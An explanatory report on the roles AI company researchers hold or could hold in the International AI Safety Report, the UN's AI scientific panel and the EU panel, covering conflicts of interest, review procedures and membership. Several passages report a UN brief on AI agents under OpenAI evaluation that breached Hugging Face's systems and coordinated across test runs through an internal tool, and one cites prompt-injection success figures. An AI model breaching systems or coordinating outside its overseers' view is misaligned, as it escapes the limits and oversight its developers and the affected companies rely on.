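# Including or excluding AI company researchers in international AI risk assessments

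## International AI risk assessments and the roles open to company researchers

An international AI risk assessment is a report in which experts from many countries tell governments what research has found about the abilities and dangers of AI systems. The experts review existing studies rather than run new experiments. They judge how strong the evidence is and record where scientists agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. They do not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) uses the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) also forbid policy recommendations. An assessment may therefore report that tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice build a biological weapon,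 but governments decide whether to license the model, restrict it or leave it alone.

Developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, have much of the knowledge that an international AI risk assessment needs. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to figures cited in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The organisers of an assessment therefore have to decide what role, if any, to give company researchers, meaning people who work for a developer or another AI firm while they take part. These researchers might write the text, vote on it, comment on it, or have no part in it.

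### Why accuracy is not enough

Governments are not bound by an assessment and act on it only if they believe it, so the experts must get the science right and also appear independent. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance, and that the people involved must also represent the range of existing views. Its main comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. But a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

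The same worry about independence came up as soon as the UN set up a panel for AI. During the General Assembly's debate on the appointments, the United Kingdom called trust in the panel's independence and rigour one of the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, Inquirer Plus reported. None of these complaints concerned companies. States also distrust one another, so Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, treat independence from industry and independence from states as separate problems.

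Company researchers can affect both the accuracy of an assessment and how much people trust it. A panel that excludes them could appear impartial and still make errors because no member knew how a developer had tested its models. Including them could lead readers to distrust the findings, even if the panel was scrupulously fair.

### Three bodies

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of the AI safety summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

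The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a standing body of 40 experts. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, for three-year terms. The panel publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when its members see a need. It covers the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, but not military uses.

The European Commission recruited the 60 experts on the EU Scientific Panel to support enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. They warn the Commission's AI Office of systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. Unlike the other two bodies, the panel does not write a general assessment for the world's governments, and its advice can contribute to action against a particular company. This gives the EU a reason for strictness that the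 others lack.

These assessments have overlapping memberships. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU Scientific Panel.

### The roles, from chair to supplier of evidence

"Taking part" in an assessment can mean anything from settling its final wording to answering an email. Most of the examples below come from the Safety Report, which has the most elaborate set of roles and credits nearly all of them in print. The UK government wrote the Safety Report's detailed rules in February 2024 for the first report. The roles are listed in order of their formal rights over the text.

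The chair of the Safety Report has the most authority. Under the 2024 rules, the chair sets the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on content, including the wording. When advisers cannot agree, the chair decides. Bengio and colleagues describe the second edition in more collegial terms, saying that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over what went in. The UN Panel's two co-chairs have less authority. The members elect them, and the General Assembly has them report on the Panel's work but does not give them the final say over its findings.

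Members and authors have a say over conclusions. A writer on the Safety Report drafts passages, weighs studies against each other and helps decide which outside comments to accept. A member of the UN Panel also drafts and reviews, and counts towards the agreement that a finding needs. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. A member can propose a finding, argue against one and, with enough colleagues, keep it out. A single member probably cannot block a sentence, since the Panel claims only "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. But the threshold for consensus is not public, and Tucker and colleagues have asked the Panel to state it.

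Government-nominated panellists have a narrower right, because they can record a dissent but cannot change a sentence that the chair wants to keep. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The 2024 rules also let panellists see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did this in the interim edition, recording a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". People with corporate jobs can be nominated. Japan's panellist for the first edition was Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*.

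Advisers could have far more power than this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN had fixed the panel's design, proposed an advisory council that could rewrite the report's language by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final text. A member of that council would have outranked most authors, so it is hard to judge an adviser's influence from the title without knowing the voting rule.

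The chair chooses the senior advisers to the Safety Report. The 2026 edition lists 24, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under the 2024 rules, they give the writers direction, advice and support, and review the consolidated draft. An adviser may persuade a writer to restructure a section or drop a weak study, but cannot insist, and the rules do not let advisers publish a dissent, so this report ranks the role below that of nominated panellists. In practice the order may well be the reverse, because an adviser who talks with the writers for months has more chances to shape a chapter than a panellist who attends a couple of meetings. Pouget and colleagues reported that the senior advisers to the interim edition included people from industry. The 2026 list does not give an AI company as any adviser's affiliation.

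Organisational reviewers comment on the consolidated draft on behalf of a company or a civil society group. The second edition lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company reviewer can point out an error or a missing study, but the writers decide whether to change the text and accept feedback "where appropriate". The list names only the firm, so readers cannot tell whether the comments came from a safety researcher or the public affairs office.

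The Safety Report thanks about seventy informal reviewers by name but doesn't give their employers. These reviewers have no formal rights over the text, and each writer decides how much weight to give their opinions. The UN Panel can also consult outside experts informally, under a clause in its founding resolution that sets no conditions on who they are.

The last role is supplying evidence. Suppliers don't edit the draft, but they can affect what there is to write about. Bengio and colleagues, for example, rely on security analyses by AI companies when they report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and Pouget and colleagues expect commercial rivalry, legal worries and conflicts of interest to influence that choice.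 Ranking roles by formal rights misses this kind of influence, because a company that withholds a test result may affect a chapter more than a reviewer who sends ten pages of comments on it.

### Some terms

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that may affect an expert's impartiality. For example, a researcher has a conflict if she owns shares in a developer and drafts the passage on whether that developer's safeguards work. She has one even if the passage is fair, because the term describes her situation, not her conduct.

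People who serve on a panel in a personal capacity serve as individuals, not as representatives of an employer or government. A company engineer serving this way can endorse a finding her employer dislikes without asking permission. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise covers only instructions, so a company engineer who makes it still draws her salary and may hope for a promotion.

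Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion or decision in which one has an interest. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about a breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. If an OpenAI employee had sat on the Panel, recusal would have meant leaving that brief to the other members.

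A firewall is a rule that lets experts with a stake in the outcome supply knowledge but not decide conclusions. For example, a developer's engineer explains to the authors how a safety test worked and answers their questions, and the authors then write their verdict on the test without him. Some writers use the word for other separations. Tucker and colleagues, for instance, want a firewall at the UN between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

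Capture occurs when a body with a public purpose comes to serve the industry it examines. It can happen without any company employees on the body, for example if a panel depends on developers for test results and softens its findings a little each year to keep receiving them. Capture is a much stronger charge than conflict of interest, though the two are easily confused. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN Panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests, but they saw this as a reason to publish the declarations, not as evidence of capture. Three months later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed "structural opacity" among the Panel's problems in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

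### Using company knowledge, taking part, deciding

People who argue about company researchers often conflate whether an assessment uses what companies know, whether company people take part in it, and whether they decide its conclusions. Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. An author can cite a developer's published safety tests without speaking to its staff. The firms that review the Safety Report take part but do not decide its conclusions. On the UN Panel, which has members from the private sector according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, company people can do both.

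Some familiar arguments about company researchers apply more to certain roles than to others. The argument that only the companies have the data is a good reason to use company data, and perhaps to have someone available to explain it, but not to give that person a vote. The argument that employees cannot judge their employer fairly is a reason to exclude them from the verdict, but a much weaker reason to stop them from correcting factual mistakes in a draft.

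A rule about membership also doesn't settle how a panel uses company evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that independence depends partly on "whose evidence is admitted", and they fault the UN Panel for warning against developers' assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about AI capabilities. A panel of forty university professors would have had the same problem, because the benchmark scores would have come from the same sources.

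Contributing is harder to separate from deciding in a meeting than on paper. Someone who explains how a test worked also suggests which results matter by what he emphasizes and what he leaves out. But the existing bodies do separate the two roles in their rules, and they draw the line in different places.

Under full membership, company researchers write and decide on the same terms as everyone else, provided they disclose their interests, as on the UN Panel. In an advisory-only role, they may comment but not draft, vote or approve, like the companies that review the Safety Report. Under exclusion, people who work for AI companies may not sit on the body, as on the EU's Scientific Panel.

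## The case for company researchers as full members

People in the AI industry called for an international scientific panel nearly two years before the UN set one up. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published days before the Bletchley summit, proposed a panel inspired by the IPCC. Three of the paper's seven authors came from the industry: Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The panel would have no regulatory powers and, at least at first, would only establish facts about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what dangers follow.

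The summary by Suleyman and colleagues leaves open whether a company employee could vote on the findings, but its principles suggest a large role for the industry. The panel would "pool knowledge from the private sector, academia, the government, and civil society", and its research would have to win the trust of companies as well as governments. The panel would also protect corporate intellectual property, so that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail". Suleyman and colleagues listed this protection under the heading "Impartial", though a critic of the industry would not use the word that way. They also asked for stable funding and analysis free of commercial bias, and evidently thought these aims were compatible with including industry scientists.

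### What an author can do that a reviewer cannot

A reviewer sees a chapter only after its authors have picked the studies and built an argument on them. Suppose the authors read that a model failed a test of hacking skill and conclude that similar models cannot break into a company's network. A researcher who has run such tests would want to know how many attempts the model got, what software it could use and whether its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, because changing any of these can turn a failure into a success. If she is an author, she can ask when the study first comes up, rather than perhaps three months later as a reviewer, when the chapter's summary and two other sections already rest on the claim and the authors are trying to meet a deadline.

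The UN Panel's thematic briefs leave the least time for review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, only a couple of months after the events, as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York. Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. When a text gets less outside review, its quality depends more on what the people writing it already know.

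One finding in the brief shows where practical experience might help. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the AI agents coordinated across separate test runs through an internal software tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between agents. How worried governments should be depends partly on whether other developers run similar tools in a similar way. An engineer at another lab could probably answer that quickly, if her employer allowed it.

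Full membership does not free company researchers to share confidential information. They normally sign confidentiality agreements, and the resolution that founded the UN Panel neither releases them from these agreements nor protects what they disclose to other members. The 2023 proposal at least recognised the problem. Without such protection, a company researcher mainly contributes judgement about which published results to believe.

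That judgement is still valuable to a body that cannot run its own experiments. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked negotiators to state clearly that the UN Panel "does not conduct new research", and the final resolution confines it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Members who doubt a published test cannot repeat it, so they have to judge from the write-up whether it was sound. People who have designed such tests are better at this than people who have only read about them.

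### Dismissal and back doors

Membership also makes it harder for companies to dismiss a report. If forty professors write that developers' safeguards are weak, a developer can reply that none of them has ever built one, but it can't say that about a panel that includes its own research director. For example, the announcement of the brief on the Hugging Face breach includes the blunt sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and the brief came from a panel with members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

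Company members did not stop the Panel from publishing a harsh finding, but this was an easy test because the incident happened at OpenAI, which has no employee on the Panel. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft owns a large stake in it. A brief about a failure at Google DeepMind or Meta would be a better test.

Although giving Meta a seat makes a report harder for the company to reject, it also makes the report easier for Meta's critics to dismiss. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict of interest or bias can undermine the reports of fully competent panels. The policy comes from the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies that convenes its own expert panels. Which effect is larger depends on which readers the report is meant to persuade.

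The remaining argument is that membership makes company influence more transparent. Authors who need to know how a company tests its models will ask somebody who works there, whatever the membership rules are. If that person is a member, her name and employer are on a public list and she must disclose her interests. If an author consults her as an outsider, she does not have to disclose them under the UN's rules, which cover only candidates and members. A ban on company members could therefore leave companies with some of the same influence while giving readers less information about it.

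This argument is sound as far as it goes, but a company with a member on the Panel can still use other channels to reach the Panel and the UN. After the Panel published its brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, dpa-AFX reported. Companies also have routes to the UN that bypass the Panel. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported on one of these, the AI for Good Global Commission, a separate group that the UN and its telecommunication agency convened. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with the president of Rwanda, and its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.

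A ban on company employees would still leave a panel with ties to industry. Oweke notes that companies fund much of AI research, and he thinks this skews the field towards commercial uses and away from studying effects on society. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company grant may be no freer than an employee. Defenders of inclusion can reasonably ask why a company salary should disqualify someone when a company grant does not, although the same point could support a wider ban.

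### The ozone precedent

The best precedent for giving industry scientists full membership is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The panel advises governments on which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon an industry could switch to them. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals have served on it and its technical committees since the early years, alongside experts from governments and universities. Few people outside those companies knew whether a new solvent would clean a circuit board properly or a new refrigerant would wreck a compressor. Governments repeatedly tightened the treaty's timetable after receiving the panel's advice, and have phased out nearly all the chemicals covered by the original treaty and its early amendments. In 2012 they gave the panel detailed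 rules on disclosure and recusal.

This record supports including company researchers on an AI panel, but the ozone treaty divides the work in a way that the UN's AI Panel does not. Under the treaty, a scientific panel assesses the state of the ozone layer and a technology panel looks at remedies, so the engineers from industry mostly did not judge how much harm their employers' products had done. On the UN's AI Panel, the same forty people assess what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and whether the safeguards work.

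The companies' incentives were different too. Governments had already agreed to binding cuts when the technology panel began work, so a manufacturer that refused to look for substitutes risked having nothing to sell. Some firms stood to make money from the substitutes, and firms that only used the chemicals wanted a cheap replacement and had no reason to defend the old product. An engineer who exaggerated the difficulty of switching was likely to be serving alongside another who had already done it. No treaty sets a deadline for AI developers. They compete fiercely, but all would lose if governments concluded that frontier models were too dangerous to sell.

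An engineer's claims about a chemical were also easier to check, because a rival could buy the solvent and try it. Outsiders can test a released AI model through its public interface, but they usually cannot see its training data, its internal versions or the tests its developer decided not to publish.

The precedent therefore best supports company membership on questions like the ozone panel's, such as whether a method of monitoring AI agents works and what it would cost to run. It gives much less support to letting a developer's employee help decide how dangerous that developer's models are.

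### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which calls for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity. Candidates had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, so a member from a company is supposed to work on the text.

Every candidate had to disclose "all conflicts of interest" in the nomination, and the members the Assembly appointed must keep their disclosures up to date. A salary from an AI company clearly counts as a conflict. But the Assembly did not say what should follow from a disclosure, so the resolution does not stop a member who reports a large shareholding in a company from drafting the passage on that company.

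The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures, but contributions to the Panel from governments, companies and foundations must be made public "in the interest of full transparency". Readers can therefore find out who pays for the Panel's work, but not which members own shares in the companies it writes about. Tucker and colleagues have called for published declarations.

No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. The cap prevents any one company from filling the Panel, but it doesn't limit the industry as a whole, so twenty companies could in theory take all forty seats.

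The UN is the only employer whose staff the Assembly excluded. According to Oweke, UN agencies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for donors' money and for influence, and governments wanted to keep them from steering the experts. Oweke also reports that developing countries wanted a loose administrative link between governments and the Panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed, but that there was wide agreement on the need to protect the Panel from big technology companies. Yet the negotiators did not bar company staff. Oweke says that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on fuller rules, so the silence on companies may not reflect a considered decision to let their employees in.

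The UN had already included corporate executives in its High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 2024 report proposed the Panel. They included Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, according to the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The precedent is weaker than it seems, because that body gave policy advice, and people expect to find interested parties among policy advisers. A scientific panel makes a stronger claim to impartiality.

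### How the UN chose the members

According to the United Nations, candidates applied through an open call between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists the three UN bodies that then reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres recommended 40 candidates. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with some weight given to government nominations. According to the UN, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, and the members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

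Industry had no reserved seats on the Panel, so company researchers competed with everyone else. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the UN gave seats to companies, but it also means nobody was responsible for making sure the companies with the most relevant knowledge had someone on the Panel.

### Who holds the company seats

In September 2026, six of the forty members listed on the UN's *Panel Members* page held posts at companies that build or sell AI, each at a different company.

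| Member | Post | Main area of work |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral (France) | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Imaging, robotics and health |
| Maximilian Nickel (Germany) | Research director at Meta | Alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia) | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | Projects with governments, non-profits and universities |
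| Silvio Savarese (Italy) | Chief scientist of Salesforce | AI agents and generative AI |
| Andrei Neznamov (Russia) | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank | AI governance and ethics |
| Román Orús (Spain) | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Quantum computing and AI |

Several of them also have another job. Savarese is a professor at Stanford, and Orús is a professor of physics. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and works for a state-controlled bank, so his case raises the question of independence from governments as much as from industry.

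The argument from hands-on experience is strongest for people who know how developers train and test frontier models, and few of the six clearly do. Nickel fits best, because his biography is the only one that mentions frontier AI and he works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Barral works for Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, but the UN describes her as an expert in imaging and robotics who leads healthcare innovation. CTV News gives her title as senior director for research and engineering, so she may know a lot about how the company tests its largest models, though her three-sentence biography is too short to tell.

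The other four are further from the frontier. CTV News reported that Tadesse's laboratory applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. This is valuable to a panel that must cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, but it has little to do with whether a new model will deceive its testers. Savarese works on AI agents, which are central to the Panel's first brief, but Salesforce mainly sells software to businesses. Neznamov works on governance. Orús's company is best known for compressing existing models to run on cheaper hardware. So two of the six company seats belong to staff of leading frontier developers, and only one of those two people has a biography that describes work on frontier AI.

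Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. When the Panel assessed the Hugging Face breach, it had no member with inside knowledge of OpenAI's systems, though such a member would have had an obvious reason not to work on that brief.

The limit of two members per nationality probably contributes to this, because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. The two American seats went to the university professors Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, which left none for an American at OpenAI or Anthropic. The four members who work for American companies all sit under other nationalities. The two Chinese seats went to Haitao Song and Jian Wang, neither of whom is listed with a current post at a developer. The limit makes sense for a body that has to represent the whole world, but it makes an open call less likely to bring in frontier engineers.

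Including company researchers can improve the Panel's geographical balance. Tadesse is its only Ethiopian member and runs a laboratory in Kenya. Large companies employ many able researchers from countries where universities have little money for AI, and a ban on company researchers would make some of them ineligible.

Organisations other than companies also build language models. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme, leads the development of SEA-LION, which the UN calls Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model. He can tell his colleagues how a team trains and evaluates such a model, but not what happens inside the largest commercial laboratories.

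### Company founders

Several members not in the table have also founded or run companies. The co-chair Maria Ressa co-founded Rappler, a news company. Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which builds language technology for Africa, and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company is one of China's main AI developers, and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since 2023.

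A ban on company staff would miss some founders' financial interests. Employees stop depending on a salary and a manager's goodwill when they leave, but founders may keep shares long after they stop working for the company, and those shares may be worth far more than a salary. None of the biographies lists who still owns what. Most of these firms are small and far from frontier models, so the sums and the temptations may well be modest. Wang's stake could be large or nothing, and readers could find out only from a published declaration.

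### Four members at American technology companies

Oweke's objection concerns a smaller group than the six in the table. He doubts that the Panel can stay free of undue influence when four of its forty experts "hold primary positions at U.S. big tech firms". He adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research that their employees had done. He doesn't name the four, but Barral, Nickel, Tadesse and Savarese fit the description.

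The United Nations has a general answer to such worries, though not one written for Oweke. Members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN says this "helps to ensure" that the Panel's advice stays impartial. Guterres went further when he presented the forty names in February 2026, saying that all of them would serve in their personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript.

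Guterres's phrase describes the members' role accurately but is misleading about the members themselves. Barral does not represent Google DeepMind on the Panel, but nobody would ordinarily call one of the company's senior managers independent of it. The more modest claim, that it helps for members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, is easier to defend. Neither addresses the part of Oweke's objection about suppressed research. If a company will not let its scientists publish an awkward result, they cannot bring it to the Panel in a personal capacity either, and a disclosure of interests will not reveal that the result exists.

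Four members out of forty are also too few to pass a finding by their votes alone. But influence also depends on who knows most about the topic. On a technical question about frontier models, a few people with direct experience could persuade a panel of generalists. Supporters of inclusion want them to contribute in exactly this way, so a critic and a supporter can agree about how much influence Nickel might have but disagree about whether to welcome it.

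An event in New York on 21 September 2026 shows how outsiders see members who serve in a personal capacity. When AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. The Straits Times report, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, introduced her in one sentence as both a Google DeepMind executive and a member of the Panel. It also mentioned a similar warning from an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July.

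Nothing suggests that Barral was speaking for her employer. The co-chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, made similar appeals for calm at the same event, and neither works for an AI company. But when a scientist's own opinion matches their company's preferred position, a suspicious reader can't tell which one they are expressing, even with the label "personal capacity".

### Rules that the members write themselves

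At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy and other rules of procedure. The UN's AI Panel has no plenary. According to Oweke, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them, with no guidance from governments or the founding resolution. In March 2026, Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that it would establish its working methods "in the span of a few months" (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). It also had to write its first report in those months.

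This arrangement keeps governments from using procedure to control the science, but it also lets a panel that includes company researchers decide how strictly to treat them. The case for full membership depends heavily on that decision, because it assumes that members declare their interests and that someone acts on the declarations. It is unclear whether the Panel has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy since its first report in July 2026.

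Pressure for a ban on company staff has grown. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has an employee on the Panel, so a ban would have left those links in place.

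## The case for company researchers as reviewers and advisers only

An assessment can address conflicts of interest without banning company researchers by letting them comment but leaving the conclusions to people with no stake in the outcome. The Safety Report works this way.

The main argument for this arrangement is that writers can check a correction without trusting the person who made it. If a company tells them they have misdated a safety test or overlooked a published study, they can look up the test or read the study. They have nothing to look up if a company researcher's opinion is that a risk is moderate and they have called it serious, and how seriously readers take that opinion will depend on how much they trust the researcher.

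*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update published that November between the two full editions, gives developers' figures on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Attacks had become less successful over time, but attackers who had ten tries still got through about half the time. An engineer at one of those developers could tell the writers whether the attackers faced the finished product, with all its filters, or only the bare model. The update also calls the success rate "relatively high", a judgement in which a developer has an obvious interest. In an advisory-only role, the engineer could explain the figures while leaving that judgement to the writers.

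Companies also gain from reviewing, because they can catch errors about their own products before governments read the assessment. They will find it harder to complain afterwards that nobody asked them, although a company that only commented can still say that the writers ignored its comments.

Reviewers can help only with what is already public. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the interim edition relied solely on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary data. If her employer lets her, a company reviewer who knows of an unpublished result that contradicts the draft can urge the writers to be careful, but they cannot cite her warning.

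### From first draft to final text

The chair begins by appointing the writers. The second edition has 33, including two lead writers and three chapter leads, and none of them lists a developer as an employer. Two of them, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, described their work in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). Clare said the writers had contracts with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, hosts the secretariat, but he said it handled only the report's delivery.

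The writers first send early drafts to informal outside reviewers, whom Clare said the team picked for their expertise on particular sections. These reviewers probably have more influence over a section's argument than anyone who comments later, because the writers have not yet fitted the section together with the rest of the report.

The team then assembles a consolidated draft and sends it to the government-nominated panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Casper said that the writers had to incorporate feedback from some of the report's formal members and advisers, but not from industry or governments. If he meant the senior advisers, they have more power in practice than the 2024 rules give them, and it matters more whether any of them works for a company.

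The writers, the chapter leads, the lead writers and the chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues do not explain what makes a comment appropriate, so the team decides. Unlike the nominated panellists, companies have no right to see a near-final version or to record a dissent in a footnote. If the writers reject a comment from Google DeepMind, the company has to object outside the report, for example in a blog post.

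The rules the UK government published in 2024 do not mention industry review, so it seems to have developed through practice. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked five British organisations for comments, none of them companies. Eight months later, the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), listed 14 industry reviewers and 19 from civil society. Bengio wrote that feedback from both groups had made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been", but he gave no examples.

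The team does not always list companies as reviewers. It published two updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. It thanked five individuals for comments and support in the first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), and three in the second, but listed no company or civil society group as a reviewer of either. If companies had no part in the updates, the updates lacked their corrections on the newest developments, which outsiders know least about.

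### Which companies reviewed the report

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition. Eleven of them had also reviewed the first.

| Edition reviewed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft |
| 2026 only | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |
| 2025 only | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu |

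The companies in the review have different interests, so they do not represent a single industry position. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI compete to build the most capable models. Deloitte is a consultancy, Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, and Digital Umuganda is a Rwandan company that works on African languages. A rule or finding that hurts OpenAI could bring business to a company that tests models.

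The major developers xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba reviewed neither edition. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to review the first edition, and no Chinese company reviewed the second. The team has not explained whether these companies declined or were never invited. The report does have other contributors from Chinese institutions. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, but none of them can correct a mistake about how DeepSeek tests its models.

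The gap matters most for the chapter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released some of the most widely used ones. Meta and Hugging Face could comment on the draft, but both have long argued publicly for open release. The reviewers therefore included companies that favor open release but not some of the companies that knew most about the models.

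The civil society list is longer, with 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, RAND, the Royal Society and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Five of them, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ one of the report's writers, and one of those writers, SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, is a chapter lead. No industry reviewer employs a writer. A company could reasonably complain that an advocacy group with a firm view on regulation may both draft the text and review it. One can correctly reply that these groups do not sell the products under assessment, but they do have donors and public positions of their own.

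The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Its members include large software companies, so its comments are hardly disinterested. At least one of the 30 civil society reviewers should therefore be counted with the 18 from industry when judging whether industry was in the minority.

### How firm the line is

The organisers seem to have wanted no current company employees among the senior advisers. The interim edition lists Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with a note that she contributed "prior to taking up her role at Meta". The first full edition repeats the note and adds a similar one for Olubayo Adekanmbi, who had moved to the company EqualyzAI. Fung may be the reason Pouget and colleagues counted industry among the interim advisers' backgrounds, since nobody on that list has a current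 company post.

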